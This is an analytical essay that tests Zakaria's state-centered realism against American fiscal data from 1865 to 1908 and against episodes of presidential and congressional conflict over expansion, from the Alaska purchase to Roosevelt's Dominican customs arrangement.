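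Zakaria says that American leaders' perceptions changed suddenly and were shaped "more by crises and galvanizing events like wars than by statistical measures". His main example is the war of 1898. He writes that victory over Spain made the growth of American power plain to these leaders, and that dramatic expansion followed. Christensen describes a similar shock in 1947, when the Truman administration suddenly realised how far Britain had declined.

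Britain around 1900 does not fit this pattern as well. Friedberg, whose study Rose summarises, found that official estimates of British power changed through "gradual, diffuse intellectual developments", which crises consolidated and speeded up, rather than steadily or in dramatic shifts after outside shocks. Perhaps a rising power learns from victories while a declining one has reasons to avoid drawing conclusions, but three cases are too few to support such a rule.

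In the American example, if victory in 1898 changed what leaders thought of their country's power, that change can explain only what came afterwards. It cannot explain why they went to war that spring, or the more active policy that Zakaria dates from Benjamin Harrison's administration, which began in 1889. Another problem is that Zakaria's sentence about sudden shifts concerns perceptions of national power, whereas his theory requires leaders to perceive a change in state power. Beating Spain's navy might have taught a president something about both, since it showed what the country had and what its government could organise, but a historian would want evidence that he drew the lesson about state power.

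The Civil War left an unprecedented national debt. Zakaria considers it relatively painless because the economy and population were growing so fast, but Sabet asks whether leaders' sense of impoverishment and exhaustion might still have held the country back. If so, that perception would explain the restraint of the 1860s and 1870s even if the state was not weak.

Rose concedes that critics might see the emphasis on perception as a "giant fudge factor", because a theorist can invoke it whenever policy and material power diverge. The worry has some basis, since Wohlforth, whose book on the Cold War centres on perceptions, found that no single measure or index of power would have predicted how the two superpowers saw the balance unless one already knew how they saw it. Researchers can address this by establishing what leaders believed from letters, cabinet papers and budget requests that predate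 the decision under study, because inferring from an annexation that the president must have felt strong would be as circular as inferring that the state was strong.

### Whether the explanation is still a realist one

Zakaria makes expansion depend on both a country's resources and its government's ability to extract them, which Legro and Moravcsik call an "unweighted combination of material and domestic political sources of power". They add that he has no general theory of why the ability to extract rises or falls, nor even a consistent interpretation of it. He allows for technological, ideological, institutional, partisan, cultural and racial influences on how much national power becomes state power. With so many influences, Legro and Moravcsik argue, almost any domestic reason for restraint or expansion becomes compatible with state-centered realism.

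Legro and Moravcsik also list the causes in Zakaria's account that they regard as liberal. These are legislatures that restrain executives, how much voters will sacrifice for foreign adventures, party politics, popular ideas about race, and republics' recognition of one another. Liberal theorists had long used these causes, for example to explain the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely if ever fight one another. Legro and Moravcsik find it ironic that Zakaria criticised Snyder for relying on domestic politics. They also find his appeal to earlier realists unconvincing. Otto Hintze, whom he cites, thought that a state's international position shaped its institutions rather than the reverse, and Hans Morgenthau thought a government should lead public opinion rather than follow it.

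The lack of a theory of state power is a smaller fault than critics suggest. An epidemiologist can show that smoking causes cancer without knowing why people smoke, and a historian can show that state power affects foreign policy without explaining where state power comes from, as long as the historian decides beforehand how to measure it. The danger is choosing the relevant domestic factor after seeing the result. Zakaria does offer industrialisation as an explanation for the American state's growth. But national power then explains state power, as Sabet objects, and state-centered realism begins to look like classical realism with a time lag.

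The complaint about borrowed causes limits what the test against defensive realism proves. Zakaria compares his theory with another realist theory, as Legro and Moravcsik say most recent realists do. Doing better than defensive realism does not show that his theory does better than a liberal one, which might explain the same refusals by Congress at least as well.

Rose had defended the combination of domestic and international causes a year before their article appeared. In his scheme, domestic institutions only affect how quickly and fully a country's foreign policy follows its relative power, so the two kinds of cause do not compete. He contrasts this with defensive realism, which in practice uses international pressure to explain sensible conduct and domestic failings to explain everything else. His scheme also predicts that countries with weak states will take longer to turn new power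 into activity abroad, or will do so by a more roundabout route. Rose acknowledges that the theory's looseness is a serious weakness because it makes the theory harder to falsify, but he thinks this is worth accepting in order to explain particular decisions.

He ends with Aristotle's advice to look for only as much precision as a subject allows. Legro and Moravcsik reply that this treats vagueness as a virtue and would surprise the many scholars who generalise about domestic politics. They are persuasive here. A quarter of a century is a long delay, and a prediction of delay has little force unless someone says roughly how long it should last.

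Brian Rathbun answers the complaint about ownership by denying that any school of thought owns domestic politics or ideas. He argues that each school may use them as long as it explains them in its own terms. Zakaria would therefore have to show that legislatures and taxes matter because they limit the use of power, not because they express what a society wants. His emphasis on frustrated presidents partly does this.

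Narizny calls neoclassical realism incoherent, unnecessary and prone to methodological errors, and urges scholars to abandon it. Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues replied in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2018). The group included Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman, who have done much to systematise the approach. A more recent article on Gaza after October 7, *Is the International System or Domestic Politics more Dominant?*, questions the priority that realists give to the international system and proposes adding international institutions as an intervening variable. Each added variable makes it easier to fit the theory to a given country and harder to name a foreign policy that would count against it.

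## What Washington could raise and spend, 1865-1908

If state power explains the American record, the federal government should have had few resources in the quiet decades after the Civil War and clearly more by the 1890s. Money is the easiest of these resources to check because the Treasury published its accounts every year.

### The federal share of output

*Government Finance and Employment* (Wallis 2006), a chapter of the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, estimates federal, state and local revenue per person at ten-year intervals, and total government revenue as a share of gross national product (GNP). Dividing that total among the three levels in proportion to their revenue gives each level's revenue as a share of GNP.

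| Year | Federal (%) | State (%) | Local (%) | All governments (%) | Federal part of all revenue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 46 |
| 1870 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 56 |
| 1880 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 49 |
| 1890 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 42 |
| 1900 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 36 |

The local figures are rough because the first complete census of American governments dates from 1902. Other estimates of the federal share differ a little. Schuyler's *A Short History of Government Taxing and Spending in the United States* puts federal receipts at 3.0 percent of output in 1900. Hungerford's *U.S. Federal Government Revenues* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report, puts them at about 3 percent on average between 1863 and 1913, and at less than 2 percent at the end of that period.

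This is awkward for Zakaria, who, according to The Mises Review, counts rising federal revenue among the things that strengthened the state. Revenue in dollars grew after the late 1870s, but no faster than the economy, and growth of this kind can't be used to choose between classical realism and state-centered realism. The federal share of the economy was also at its highest in 1870, when the country was hardly expanding abroad.

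Wallis estimates that Washington raised $9.82 a head in 1870, against $7.82 for the states and localities together, and that the two were about level in 1880. These figures conflict with Zakaria's claim, as reported in the Foundation for Economic Education's review, that the states and localities took in much more than Washington between 1865 and 1889. The localities moved ahead only later. By 1900, when the United States already held the Philippines and Puerto Rico, they and the states raised $11.26 a head to Washington's $6.42.

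Zakaria's comparison of the United States with Europe is better supported. Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht's *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000) estimates the combined spending of all levels of government. Around 1870 this was roughly 13 percent of output in France, 10 percent in Germany, 9 percent in Britain and 7 percent in the United States. By 1913 the European figures had risen to about 17, 15 and 13 percent, while the American figure had barely changed. Britain's central government alone took about 6 percent of output around 1890, more than twice Washington's share.

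But a small share of a very large economy is still a lot of money. British central revenue at the end of the 1880s was about £90 million, or some $435 million at the exchange rate of the time, and US federal revenue in 1889 was $387 million. Washington was collecting nearly as much as London, which had the largest navy in the world. Germany also shows that tax revenue and army strength were only loosely related. Its imperial government had almost no direct taxes before 1913 and relied on customs, excises and payments from the member states, yet it kept one of the strongest armies in Europe, partly because, unlike the United States, it conscripted young men in peacetime.

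### Taxes left over from the Civil War

Nearly all federal money came from taxes on consumption. Hungerford calculates that between 1863 and 1913 customs duties supplied 49 percent of federal revenue and excises about 40 percent. Before 1863 customs had supplied 85 percent. Congress raised tariffs in every year of the Civil War, and in 1862 it created a permanent Bureau of Internal Revenue to collect new excises and an income tax. After the war it kept the high tariffs and the excises on drink and tobacco. The Foundation's reviewer corrects Zakaria, who writes that Congress reduced or removed the wartime tariffs.

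The income tax brought in $73 million in 1866, but Congress abolished it in 1872, when the budget was already in surplus. Congress passed a new income tax in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down the next year as a direct tax not apportioned among the states. A lasting income tax came only after the Constitution was amended in 1913.

The federal government could collect customs duties and excises with few officials, because imports came through a limited number of ports and distillers worked at known premises. But these taxes were less useful for funding a president's plans. Customs receipts followed trade, falling from $203 million in 1893 to $132 million in 1894 during a depression. Tariff rates also determined how much protection manufacturers received, so adjusting them to pay for a squadron would have reopened the most bitter economic argument of the period.

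By Hungerford's figures, customs duties and excise taxes together raised about $367 million in 1882 and $323 million in 1897, the last full year before the war with Spain. Prices had fallen, so the later sum probably bought at least as much, but the economy had grown far larger.

### Twenty-eight surpluses

The federal budget was in surplus every year from 1866 to 1893. The figures here up to 1889 come from the U.S. Treasury's *Amount of Estimated and Actual Revenue and Expenditure of the United States* and are in millions of dollars for fiscal years ending in June. They exclude loans, debt repayments and, for 1888 and 1889, the premiums the Treasury paid to buy back its own bonds.

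| Year | Surplus | Year | Surplus | Year | Surplus | Year | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | 37 | 1872 | 97 | 1878 | 21 | 1884 | 104 |
| 1867 | 133 | 1873 | 43 | 1879 | 7 | 1885 | 63 |
| 1868 | 28 | 1874 | 2 | 1880 | 66 | 1886 | 94 |
| 1869 | 48 | 1875 | 13 | 1881 | 100 | 1887 | 103 |
| 1870 | 102 | 1876 | 29 | 1882 | 146 | 1888 | 120 |
| 1871 | 91 | 1877 | 30 | 1883 | 133 | 1889 | 105 |

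In the official series, the federal surplus was roughly $85 million in 1890, $27 million in 1891 and $10 million in 1892. *The Dread Federal Surplus*, an American Heritage article from about 1989, gives a surplus of less than $2.5 million for 1893, followed by six years of deficits.

For most of these years, the federal government could afford to expand, contrary to Gordon's claim in The Mises Review that limited taxation usually left it unable to fund expansionist schemes. Alaska cost $7.2 million, about a twentieth of the federal surplus in the year of the treaty. Secretary of State Seward agreed to pay Denmark $7.5 million for two Caribbean islands, but the Senate never approved the treaty. In 1882, the surplus was nearly ten times the navy's annual budget.

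Wallis points out that official accounts count debt repayment as neither spending nor revenue, so a government can report a surplus but have nothing extra to spend because it has used the money to pay off loans. The national debt fell from $2,436 million in 1870 to $2,090 million in 1880 and $1,122 million in 1890. In 1870 it equalled about six years of federal revenue, so a cautious secretary of the treasury had good reason to put repayment before acquiring Caribbean islands. The surpluses of 1874 and 1879 were also too small to pay for much. One can therefore still argue that Washington was short of money in practice for the first fifteen years after the war.

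This is much harder to argue for the 1880s. The surplus averaged over $100 million a year, and officials expected it. For fiscal year 1882, the Treasury had estimated receipts of $400 million and spending of $270 million. To redeem bonds early, the Treasury had to pay their holders more than face value, and these premiums came to $8.3 million in 1888 alone. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Amount of Revenue of the United States*, the Treasury's cash balance rose from $232 million in July 1880 to $659 million in July 1888, although part of it backed paper certificates that the public held. President Cleveland complained in 1887 of "indefensible extortion". He tried to lower the tariff, failed, and lost the election of 1888.

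### How Congress spent it

The Congress that met in December 1889 decided to spend the surplus. American Heritage describes how Congress raised the tariff further, bought large amounts of silver, and voted many millions for rivers and harbours. Congress also improved the coastal defences, although the only plausible enemy was Britain, with which the United States had been at peace for seventy-four years. Annual spending on the navy rose from an average of about $15 million in the early 1880s to $26 million in 1891 and more than $30 million in 1893.

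The largest sums went to Union veterans and their families. In 1866, 127,000 pensioners received about $15.5 million in all. A law of 1890 extended pensions to veterans who could not work, whether or not the war had disabled them. By 1893 nearly a million people were on the rolls, and American Heritage puts the cost at $165 million, more than five times the navy's budget. Veterans whom the Pension Bureau turned down could ask a congressman for a private bill granting them a pension, and Congress sometimes passed hundreds of these in a day.

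So the government had money, and it could run a payments system covering a million people when Congress wanted one. The words "for its purposes" in Zakaria's definition are hard to apply here because Congress and the executive had different purposes. Congress funded its own generously, but the president and the secretary of state could not draw on the same funds without a vote. The American state of the 1880s therefore looks weak only if Congress doesn't count as part of it, and even then it had the revenue but lacked permission to spend it.

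Foreign threats don't explain the naval spending very well either, which supports Zakaria's argument against defensive realism. The government bought warships when the country was safe and it had more money than it could easily spend, and steelmakers welcomed the orders.

### Officials, ships and soldiers

Besides money and votes, a government needs people to carry out its decisions. By official counts, the federal civilian workforce grew from about 51,000 in 1871 to 100,000 in 1881, 157,000 in 1891 and 239,000 in 1901. It grew much faster than the population, and it was already growing well before the war with Spain, as Zakaria's account requires. But more than half of these people worked for the Post Office, and the State Department had fewer than a hundred employees in Washington as late as 1900.

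For most of the period the parties handed out federal jobs as rewards, a practice known as patronage, and expected the holders to contribute part of their salaries to campaigns. In 1881 a man who had wanted a government post shot President Garfield, and in January 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act. The act required competitive examinations for certain posts and forbade superiors to extract political contributions. At first it covered only about a tenth of the workforce. Presidents could add posts by executive order, and often did so shortly before leaving office, which protected the people they had appointed. By 1901 the examinations covered more than two-fifths of a much larger workforce.

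The reform probably made the government more competent, but it also weakened the president in one way, because jobs had been one of the few things he could offer a congressman in return for a vote.

The Union navy had nearly 700 vessels in 1865, but the government soon sold or laid up most of them. By the early 1880s the navy consisted mostly of wooden ships with outdated guns. Congress authorised three steel cruisers and a dispatch vessel in 1883, and three battleships in 1890. Building them took time because American firms had to learn how to make heavy armour and guns. The *Maine*, which Congress approved in 1886, did not enter service until 1895.

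When the war with Spain began in 1898, the navy had four modern first-class battleships, all of which Congress had authorized in 1890 and 1892. By the end of 1908 it had twenty-five, and Theodore Roosevelt had sent sixteen of them around the world.

According to the Foundation's review, Zakaria counts the start of the new navy in the 1880s among the six cases of expansion he finds between 1865 and 1889, so the same ships can't also be used as evidence of state power in testing the theory.

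The army hardly changed before 1898. Gerstle (2010), in *A State Both Strong and Weak*, writes that it had barely 25,000 troops just before the Spanish-American War. Congress enlarged it to a maximum of about 100,000 in 1901, after the United States had acquired overseas territories and while it was fighting Filipinos who wanted independence. In 1903 Elihu Root, the secretary of war, obtained a general staff to plan operations, and a new law brought the state militias closer to the regular army.

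### Novak's objection

In *The Myth of the "Weak" American State* (2008), the historian William Novak argued that scholars had long underestimated the American state because they looked for it in the wrong places. He used the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with society, and infrastructural power, which is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions there. Novak argued that American governments had a great deal of infrastructural power, spread over courts, clerks, police forces and a huge number of local authorities, and that they enlisted private companies for public aims.

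Other historians had been reaching similar conclusions. In a book described by Legal History Blog (2009), Brian Balogh finds a powerful but often inconspicuous national government in the nineteenth century, which worked through land distribution, the postal system and laws that helped companies grow. He also thinks no period was "less representative of America's past" than the laissez-faire decades after the Civil War. In an exchange on Novak's article, described in Legal History Blog's *Novak, "The Myth of the 'Weak' American State"* (2010), John Fabian Witt agrees with Novak that law is a feature of state power rather than an obstacle to it.

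Novak's argument undermines any general claim that the American state was weak, and Zakaria sometimes makes such claims. The revenue figures support Novak here, since local governments took a growing share of output from 1880 onwards, and a country that can build and pay for schools, roads and waterworks is able to tax itself. His argument does much less harm to the narrower claim that presidents could not direct resources abroad, because county courts and school districts had no foreign policy, and a president could not use a railway company with a federal land grant to annex Santo Domingo.

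In his reply to Novak, Gerstle accepts much of the argument but thinks the same features made the state weak as well as strong. The states often frustrated national policy, and private interests used their closeness to government for their own ends. Railway companies helped Washington span the continent and profited well from the terms, while party machines handed out building contracts in return for bribes. He adds that if all successful modern states have infrastructural power, it cannot explain why one of them became so powerful in world affairs.

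Gerstle also attributes the small army to a deep and longstanding American dislike of large professional forces, and the modest size of the later empire partly to strong anti-imperialist movements. This is less helpful to Zakaria, because on this view the government was unwilling to keep a larger army, whether or not it was able to.

### Whether the state came before the war

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote of European history that "war made the state, and the state made war." Rulers needed taxes and officials to fight, and having them made the next war easier. Zakaria argues that a stronger American state led to expansion, but if the state grew because of the Spanish-American War of 1898, he has part of the sequence backwards.

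| Instrument | Before the war with Spain | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and excise receipts | $323 million (1897) | $546 million (1901) |
| Civilian workforce | 157,000 (1891) | 239,000 (1901) |
| First-class battleships | 4 (early 1898) | 25 (1908) |
| Regular army | about 25,000 (early 1898) | up to about 100,000 (law of 1901) |

The dates support each side on different instruments of state power. Before 1898, the federal workforce grew, civil service examinations began and the first modern warships were built. The larger army, the jump in revenue and most of the battleships came after. In March 1898, with war likely and the budget in deficit, Congress gave President McKinley $50 million for defence without an opposing vote. It had earlier refused far smaller sums when the Treasury was full, so a shortage of funds seems a poor explanation for those refusals.

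Hungerford finds that the big changes in the federal tax system came with the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. He names neither the war with Spain nor the industrialisation of the 1880s and 1890s, which Zakaria believes produced the modern American state. The excises of the war with Spain raised a great deal of money, but Congress repealed most of them within four years. Federal receipts still never fell below $541 million between 1901 and 1908, compared with about $350 million in 1897, according to the official *Summary of Receipts, Outlays, and Surpluses or Deficits*. Wallis observes that revenue also stays high for several years after larger wars. But output grew so quickly that the federal share of it was lower by 1913 than before the war.

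The federal government ran surpluses in five of the eight years from 1901 to 1908, according to *Federal Surplus or Deficit*, a series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online data service. Its largest deficit from 1901 to 1907, $43 million, came in 1904, when it paid Panama and a French company a total of $50 million for the right to build the canal and the work already done. The United States bought its most valuable foreign foothold in a deficit year, after running surpluses through most of the decades in which it bought almost nothing abroad.

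The Civil War did more than any other war to build the federal government's finances. It produced the tariffs, excises and tax bureau behind the surpluses, as well as the debt and pensions that absorbed so much of them. This partly fits Tilly's formula that war makes states and states make war, but the United States did not fight a foreign war for the next thirty-three years. Gerstle and a historian interviewed in La Vie des idées (2011) both place the decisive centralisation much later, around the Second World War, and Gerstle stresses that the army shrank again after the First World War, to 130,000 by 1923.

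The share of output that Washington collected was not rising before 1898, so the best evidence that the state was growing stronger in those years is the growth in its staff. For Zakaria's explanation of the timing to work, it has to rest mostly on a change in what presidents could do without the consent of Congress.

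## Who could commit the country abroad: presidents against Congress

Congress could block a president who wanted more influence abroad in three ways. A treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Buying territory required an appropriation, which both houses had to pass. Congress also set by law how many soldiers, sailors, diplomats and clerks the government could employ, so a president needed its approval for any additional people to garrison or govern a new possession. He could negotiate, recognise foreign governments and command existing forces without congressional approval.

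The two-thirds rule was the hardest to satisfy. When 56 senators voted, 19 could defeat a treaty that the other 37 wanted. The House of Representatives had no vote on treaties, but it could refuse to pay for what the Senate had approved. A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking for a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Congress annexed Texas that way in 1845, a year after the Senate had rejected a treaty by 34 votes to 16, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

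Ryan reports in Times Higher Education that, in Zakaria's account, Congress was stronger than the president after the Civil War, and power shifted towards the executive from the mid-1880s. If so, presidents' projects abroad should have failed in the 1860s and 1870s, and similar ones should have succeeded by the 1890s.

### Alaska and the Danish islands

On the evening of March 29, 1867, the Russian minister in Washington, Eduard de Stoeckl, offered to sell Alaska to Secretary of State Seward. They had a deal by four the next morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Alaska Purchase*. The price was $7.2 million. Charles Sumner, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke for the treaty for three and a half hours. The Senate approved it by 37 votes to 2 on April 9, according to Voteview's roll-call record, *40th Congress > Senate > Vote 70*.

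The House then held back the money for more than a year. Some members disliked the price or the land, some resented not being consulted, and many Republicans hated President Andrew Johnson. Cadwalader Washburn, who led the opposition, argued that nobody in the country had asked for Alaska when Seward negotiated the treaty, according to USGenNet's *The Purchase of Alaska*. But the House was deciding whether to pay for land that the United States already occupied. American officers had raised the flag at Sitka in October 1867, and the treaty's payment deadline had passed in April 1868.

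The House approved the money for Alaska on July 14, 1868, by 113 to 43, according to the Library of Congress' *Seward's Folly*. An older Library of Congress page gives 48 votes against, but EBSCO, a reference publisher, also gives 43. The two houses still had to agree on a text, because the House wanted the law to say that such treaties needed its consent. Voteview records that the House accepted a compromise on July 23 by 91 to 48. Stoeckl, the Russian minister, apparently paid people in Congress to speed up the process, which may have helped a weak executive get its appropriation.

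Seward had also been looking for a naval base in the Caribbean, as Anders Bo Rasmussen recounts in *Dollars and Dominion*, a chapter of a book on Scandinavian settlers in the Civil War era. In October 1867, Seward's representative in Copenhagen signed a treaty to buy St. Thomas and St. John for $7.5 million. The few islanders entitled to vote approved the sale by 1,244 to 22 in January 1868, and the Danish parliament ratified the treaty on January 28, according to the naval historian Bjerg.

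The Senate never voted on the purchase treaty with Denmark. Sumner's committee had it by the end of December 1867, and the deadline for ratification was February 24, 1868. That day the House impeached Johnson for removing his secretary of war without the Senate's permission. Denmark extended the deadline, and its envoys appeared twice before the committee in early 1869, as The Reconstruction Era's *Reconstruction Colonization* describes, but without success. Ulysses Grant, who became president that March, regarded the purchase as Seward's project and did not pursue it.

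Johnson and Seward wanted to buy both Alaska and St. Thomas, and Sumner's committee handled both treaties. The prices were nearly the same, and the treaties came seven months apart. The weakness of the American state therefore can't explain on its own why one purchase went through and the other did not. Rasmussen, drawing on the historian Eric Love, points to differences between the territories. Alaska was on the continent, and many Americans thought cold places suitable for white settlement and the tropics unsuitable. Offending Russia also mattered more than offending Denmark, and the Danes were less willing to pay bribes.

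The timing hurt the second treaty as well, since Johnson's quarrel with Congress was much worse by 1868. In his speech supporting the Alaska purchase, Sumner had warned against making it a precedent for negotiating treaties without the Senate. In November 1867 the House declared by about two to one that it felt no obligation to pay for further purchases of territory. Seward had written to his minister in Copenhagen that September that Americans had "come to value dollars more and dominion less". He had reason to exaggerate because he was trying to hurry the Danes, but he blamed the national mood rather than the Senate's rules.

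### Grant and Santo Domingo

Grant was much keener on Santo Domingo, now the Dominican Republic. In November 1869 his agent negotiated a treaty to annex the whole country in return for $1.5 million towards its debts, and a separate lease of Samaná Bay. The government could easily afford the sum, which was about 1.5 percent of the federal surplus for 1870.

In *President U.S. Grant's message to the Senate*, of May 31, 1870, Grant argued that the Dominican Republic commanded the entrance to the Caribbean and the trade route across the isthmus of Central America. He said it would buy American goods and supply sugar, coffee and tobacco in return, and that its free labour would undermine slavery in Cuba and Brazil. He also warned that a European power was ready to pay $2 million for Samaná Bay alone. A defensive realist could cite that warning, but Grant did not name the power, and most of the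 message is about trade and national greatness.

On June 30, 1870, the Senate divided 28 to 28 on annexing the Dominican Republic, leaving Grant ten votes short of the 38 he needed for a two-thirds majority. *The Baltimore Sun* reported the tie and thirteen abstentions the next day, according to Not Even Past's *An Overlooked Success*. Opponents objected to the Dominicans' race and religion, feared that the American republic would become an empire, or suspected speculators were behind the scheme, according to Teaching American History's *Special Message Regarding the Annexation of Santo Domingo*. Sumner, who led them, also thought annexation would threaten the independence of neighbouring Haiti. Even Grant's secretary of state, Hamilton Fish, had little enthusiasm for it.

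Grant tried again that December. In his annual message, reproduced by Project Gutenberg, he asked Congress to authorise a new negotiation and suggested annexing the country by joint resolution, as with Texas. The vice president can break a tie on a joint resolution, so the same 28 votes might have been enough in the Senate. Congress agreed only to send a commission of inquiry. The commission reported favourably, and in April 1871 Grant, in *Message from President U. S. Grant to House of Representatives*, left the matter to Congress and the people, "against whose will I have no policy to enforce", but no annexation followed.

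In the same message Grant wrote that when he took office he "did not dream of instituting any steps" to acquire islands, and that agents of the Dominican president had approached him. He was answering charges of corruption, so he had a motive to present himself as reluctant. But if his account is true, the invitation explains the timing of his interest better than any growth in American power does.

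### Cuba, where the president held back

Cubans rebelled against Spain in 1868 and fought for ten years. Gordon, in The Mises Review, quotes Zakaria as writing that Seward saw an opening to acquire the island late in his term but "decided that congressional obstinacy made pursuing such a path futile". Gordon adds that Grant tried much harder to get Cuba, but he seems to be confusing it with Santo Domingo. Grant's administration offered to mediate a settlement under which the Cubans would pay Spain for independence. In June 1870, many members of the House wanted to recognise the rebels as a belligerent power, which would have made it easier for them to buy arms and borrow money. Grant sent a message opposing recognition and got his way.

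On October 31, 1873, a Spanish warship captured the *Virginius*, a steamer that flew the American flag and carried men and weapons to the Cuban rebels. The Spanish authorities in Santiago shot 53 people on board, some of them Americans, and public meetings in the United States called for war. Congress was not in session. President Grant put the navy on a war footing and authorised it to spend up to its entire annual appropriation, "trusting to Congress and the public opinion of the American people" to justify this afterwards. His words are in a digest of his messages published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

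Fish meanwhile negotiated. Spain returned the ship and the surviving prisoners in December and later paid an indemnity of $80,000, and the American attorney general concluded that the *Virginius* had had no right to fly the American flag. Congress had not stopped Grant from going to war. The fleet that assembled off Florida was old and slow, and a better one might have tempted him, but Fish had been trying to avoid a war over Cuba since 1869.

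### Hawaii and the joint resolution

American planters in Hawaii wanted to sell sugar duty-free in the United States, and Seward's State Department signed a treaty to allow this in May 1867. The Senate was still considering it three years later. According to Voteview, a motion to set the treaty aside failed by 22 votes to 21 on June 1, 1870, but the treaty then fell well short of the two-thirds vote it needed. A similar treaty succeeded in 1875 and tied Hawaii's economy closely to the American market.

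In January 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the Hawaiian queen, with the support of the American minister and marines from a visiting cruiser. President Benjamin Harrison, who had already lost re-election, sent the Senate an annexation treaty in mid-February. Grover Cleveland succeeded him on March 4, withdrew the treaty on March 9 and sent an investigator, who reported that the American minister and the marines had made the coup possible. The government had the same revenue, staff and legal powers in March as in February, but a different president. Beisner's objection about the change from Carter to Reagan therefore also applies to this case, which falls within the period Zakaria studies.

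William McKinley signed a new treaty to annex Hawaii in June 1897 but, like Grant, could not get two-thirds of the Senate to support his treaty. More than 21,000 people in Hawaii, most of them Native Hawaiians, petitioned against annexation. By February 1898 the treaty's supporters could count on only 46 senators, and they needed 60 if every senator voted. They had a bare majority, so they turned to a joint resolution, which needed only a majority in each house.

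The war with Spain began in April, and American troops were soon stopping in Honolulu on their way to the Philippines. The House passed the annexation resolution by 209 to 91 on June 15, the Senate passed it by 42 to 21 on July 6, and McKinley signed it the next day. The Senate vote was exactly two-thirds of those voting, enough for a treaty. Many absent senators had paired off, one for and one against, and their votes would probably have lowered the proportion a little. Still, support had clearly grown since February, and the war seems to have mattered at least as much as the easier procedure.

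### McKinley's war

On April 11, 1898, McKinley asked Congress for authority to end the fighting in Cuba by force, without recognising the rebels' government. The Senate went further and voted to recognise it, but McKinley's allies had the clause removed when the two houses reconciled their versions of the resolution. Congress also promised, in the Teller Amendment, that the United States would not annex Cuba. McKinley signed the resolution on April 20, and Congress declared war on April 25.

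Once the war began, the president could use his powers as commander in chief. Commodore George Dewey destroyed a Spanish squadron in Manila Bay on May 1. Within days McKinley ordered an army expedition to the Philippines, which Congress had hardly discussed, and American troops took Manila on August 13. Three of the five men McKinley sent to negotiate peace in Paris were members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who would later vote on their own treaty. One of these senators was among the delegation's two opponents of empire.

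The Treaty of Paris gave the United States the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam in exchange for $20 million. The Senate approved it on February 6, 1899, by 57 votes to 27, one more than the two-thirds it needed. Fighting between American and Filipino troops had broken out two days earlier, and Beisner attributes the narrow approval to the shock of this news. On February 14, the vice president broke a tie to defeat a resolution promising the Filipinos eventual independence.

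McKinley had made it hard for the Senate to refuse him, though he had not overruled it. Senators who voted no would have left the war with Spain formally unfinished while American soldiers were under fire. The House had faced a milder version of this choice in 1868, when the American flag was already flying at Sitka.

### Acting first and asking later

In June 1900 the Boxers, a Chinese movement supported by the imperial government, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing. McKinley sent several thousand troops to join an international relief force without calling back Congress, which had adjourned earlier that month. Zakaria, whom Gordon quotes in The Mises Review, writes that no president had ever before used force against a recognised government "without obtaining a declaration of war".

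The claim depends heavily on the word "recognized". In 1871, under Grant, an American squadron accompanied a diplomatic mission to Korea. Korean forts fired on it, and American sailors and marines captured the forts and killed more than 200 Koreans. Grant then left the subject "for such action as Congress may see fit to take", in the Office of the Historian's summary. The United States had no treaty with Korea, so Korea arguably falls outside Zakaria's wording, but the episode shows that a president in the quiet years could fight on another continent without asking Congress first. McKinley's expedition was much larger, and he could send it quickly because he had troops in the Philippines, whom Congress had provided for another purpose.

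Panama is weaker evidence that a president could act without Congress than Theodore Roosevelt's boasting suggests. In 1902 Congress authorised him to buy out the French canal company and make an agreement with Colombia, which then ruled Panama. If Colombia would not agree within a reasonable time, he was to build the canal in Nicaragua. The US Senate approved a treaty with Colombia by 73 to 5 in March 1903, but the Colombian Senate rejected it in August. Panama rebelled on November 3, with American warships at hand to keep Colombian reinforcements away, and Roosevelt recognised the new republic three days later. The United States and Panama signed a treaty on November 18, and the US Senate approved it by 66 to 14 in February 1904. Roosevelt later said that he "took the Canal Zone and let Congress debate". He had bypassed Colombia's government and ignored the instruction about Nicaragua, but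 most senators wanted a canal and voted for his treaty.

Roosevelt did bypass the Senate over the Dominican Republic. By 1904 the country could not pay its European creditors, and Roosevelt feared that their governments would collect by force. In February 1905 his representative signed an agreement under which Americans would run the Dominican customs houses and divide the proceeds between the Dominican government and its creditors. Roosevelt submitted the agreement to the Senate, which ended its session in March without voting. In April he put the plan into effect anyway, as a temporary arrangement between the two governments. American collectors gave 45 percent of the receipts to the Dominican government and deposited the rest in a New York bank for the creditors. This lasted until 1907, when the Senate approved a revised treaty. Roosevelt wrote in his autobiography that "the Constitution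 did not forbid my doing what I did".

Roosevelt's customs arrangement with the Dominican Republic avoided the three points at which Congress could have stopped it. It was not a treaty, the customs receipts covered the cost, and the collectors were formally Dominican appointments. Grant had wanted to annex the country 35 years earlier, and he could have tried something similar when it asked for American protection in 1873. Instead he sent the request to Congress for its "consideration and determination". The comparison is imperfect because Roosevelt wanted much less than annexation. But the relevant text of the Constitution had not changed, and part of the difference lay in what each president believed he was entitled to do.

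### When the president's authority grew

These are the main Senate votes, with the number that each measure needed.

| Date | Measure | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 1867 | Alaska treaty | 37 | 2 | 26 |
| June 30, 1870 | Santo Domingo treaty | 28 | 28 | 38 |
| July 6, 1898 | Hawaii joint resolution | 42 | 21 | 32 |
| February 6, 1899 | Treaty with Spain | 57 | 27 | 56 |
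| March 17, 1903 | Canal treaty with Colombia | 73 | 5 | 52 |
| February 23, 1904 | Canal treaty with Panama | 66 | 14 | 54 |

The easiest approval of an acquisition came in 1867, when, according to Zakaria, the state was at its weakest, and the closest vote came in 1899. The votes do not show a steady shift toward the president from the mid-1880s.

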